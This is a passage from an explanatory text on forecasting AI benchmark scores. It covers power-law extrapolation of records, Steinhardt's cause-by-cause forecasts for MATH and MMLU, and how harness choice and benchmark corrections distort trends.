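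Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, offer a more sophisticated direct extrapolation. It uses no model sizes, datasets or compute, only the sequence of past records. They first studied speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because some games have more than 50 successive records. They then applied the same idea to AI benchmarks:

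ln(gain) = α + β × ln(t) + ε

Here the gain is the improvement in logits from record t to the next, α is a constant for each benchmark, β sets how quickly gains shrink, and ε is random error. The average α is −1.55 and β is −0.57, so a typical gain is 0.21 logits after the first record, 0.085 after the fifth and 0.057 after the tenth.

If the fifth record is 70%, the next will typically be just under 72%. However, the random error has a standard deviation of about 1 on the log scale, so the gain could be seven times as large or a seventh as large. The 95% range for the next record is 70.2% to 81%.

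All benchmarks share one value of β, and the fit pulls each benchmark's α towards the average. This helps when a benchmark has little history. In a speedrunning test that fitted only three records per game category, the shared model had an error of 3.29%, compared with 3.54% for separate fits and 3.55% for a forecast of no change. With 30 records, the separate fits were slightly better, at 1.25% against 1.27%.

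The AI data contained 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to 254 of these benchmarks, leaving out the latest improvement on each, and then used the model to predict the omitted improvements. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change.

This test is biased against the no-change forecast, which had to be wrong because every target was a new record. It also isn't a strict back-test, since the fit may include results from other benchmarks that came out after the result being predicted. Forecasting the score on a given date also requires an estimate of the time between records. Erdil and Sevilla included one only for speedrunning, where forecasts eight weeks ahead had an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for the no-change forecast.

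Large jumps are rare but possible under the fitted model. Scores on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3%, a gain of 2.6 logits, which is about 12 times the typical first gain. The modeled chance of a jump that large is less than 2%. Still, with hundreds of benchmarks, a few will make the large jumps that people remember.

### Forecasting by cause: MATH and MMLU in 2023

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up the contest whose first forecasts came due on the day of the Minerva result. He commissioned the forecasts from the platform Hypermind in 2021. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected scores of about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU by June 2022, and thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual scores were 50% on MATH and 68% on MMLU. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters had.

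A forecast from model size would probably have missed the jump too, since accuracy had risen very slowly with size in the tests published with MATH. Minerva gained from extra training on mathematical text, from working through problems step by step, and from generating many solutions and choosing the most common answer. The last of these added nearly 17 percentage points, while making the model almost nine times larger added about 7.

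In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. In a one-hour session, he and his research group listed possible causes of progress on MATH and guessed how much each might add. A year later, Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) estimated how much each had contributed.

| Cause | Guess in July 2022, points | Estimate after the result, points |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection among several answers | 8, possibly up to 25 | 0 |
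| More mathematical text for fine-tuning | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | a couple, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training text | not listed | 2 |

He doubted that every improvement would happen, so he didn't just add up the guesses. His median forecast was a gain of 21 points if a large company tried to improve the score, and he gave a 12% chance of no significant progress. He also considered the trend, which gave 85% if extended in a straight line and 71% if progress continued at 60% of its earlier speed. He then moved his median slightly towards the 74% median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and ended at 73%.

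For MMLU, he split the benchmark by subject. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics exams, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those exams are 19 of the 57 in MMLU, so a model that matched Minerva on them and Chinchilla on the rest would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points and reach 74.2%. He thought there was a 65% chance that someone would build such a model.

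He also allowed for the chance that nobody would release a better language model. He counted six major advances since the start of 2019, a rate of 1.7 a year. If such advances arrive at random, the chance of none in the following year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. After he added the trend and some smaller improvements, his median forecast was 82%.

The table compares these medians with simpler forecasts and gives errors in percentage points in brackets. The straight-line forecast for MMLU uses his estimate of 1.2 points of progress a month.

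| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% (−19.3) | 67.5% (−18.9) |
| Past trend in a straight line | 85.1% (+15.5) | 81.9% (−4.5) |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% (−5.5) | 72.5% (−13.9) |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% (+3.4) | 82% (−4.4) |
| *Result* | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He ranked the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters from the same tournament, and Hypermind. Because the tournament asked about 2024, he had to compare its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. The final results support his ranking of the experts above the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts had given the eventual outcomes on MATH and MMLU probabilities of 21%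 and 25%, and the superforecasters had given them 9% and 7%.

Two good forecasts are weak evidence that splitting progress by cause improves forecasting. On MMLU, a straight-line forecast was just as accurate. On MATH, Steinhardt's total was close, but the two causes he expected to add 8 and 5 points added nothing or slightly lowered the score, while reasoning and model size added more than he expected. His after-the-fact estimates of what each cause added are also guesses, because OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4, the model behind both records. His forecasts also drew on trends and Metaculus, so their accuracy can't be credited entirely to the list of causes.

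The exercise helped him find specific mistakes. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text, and that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects.

### When the result depends on the test

Even the 69.6% on MATH depended on the contest's rules. The researchers who set that record also had a better method for selecting answers, which added about 10 points. Steinhardt disqualified it because they had trained it on data the rules didn't allow. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool that runs code. Commenters on his post disagreed about whether such a score should count, since a calculator makes many competition problems much easier.

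ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar games without instructions and scores how efficiently they solve them compared with people, is a more extreme case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day in September 2026. The difference came from the harness, the program that connects the model to the test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

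Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the other one, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. At the maximum setting, the gap between the harnesses was 3.7 logits, more than seven times the yearly gain in the invented forecast above. A prediction of 65% for Astra's highest score would have been about 2 points too high with the Standard harness and 35 points too low with the other.

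Forecasters had some warning, because in July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that similar settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Even so, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes widespread coverage, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 3.0 logits rather than 9.4. That is still far more than a residual error of 0.3 logits would explain.

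ARC Prize now reports scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness suits forecasts that compare developers, and the Provider Adapter suits forecasts of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A forecaster has to choose one harness in advance and use past scores from it.

Changes to the questions cause similar trouble. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set. Scores rose for all models, but the ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark.

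Drawing a trend line from the 40.7% of late 2025 to this 87% would count the correction of the benchmark as model progress. In the original Tiers 1–3, 43% of problems had errors. If models could get no credit for those problems, a score of 40.7% was equivalent to about 71% on the problems without errors, and the apparent gain of 2.3 logits would shrink to 1.0.

The 2025 survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, less than a point from the published score. Given the correction, however, the forecasters may have underestimated how good models were at mathematics.

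### A checklist for published forecasts

- Which version of the benchmark, harness, number of attempts, spending limit and date does the forecast specify?
- Is the target the record, the best open model or a typical new model, and do the past scores come from the same group?
- Do the input figures come from developers or from outside estimates, and did anyone infer them from benchmark scores?
- Does the forecast include better methods exactly once, either in the slope or as a separate term?
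- What ceiling does the curve have, and how much does the forecast change with a different one?
- Does the range include a residual error from a back-test, or only the uncertainty in the fitted line?
- Did the method beat both no change and direct extrapolation on several dates, over a period as long as the forecast's?
- How far does the forecast move if growth in compute halves, and does it assume that methods slow down too?
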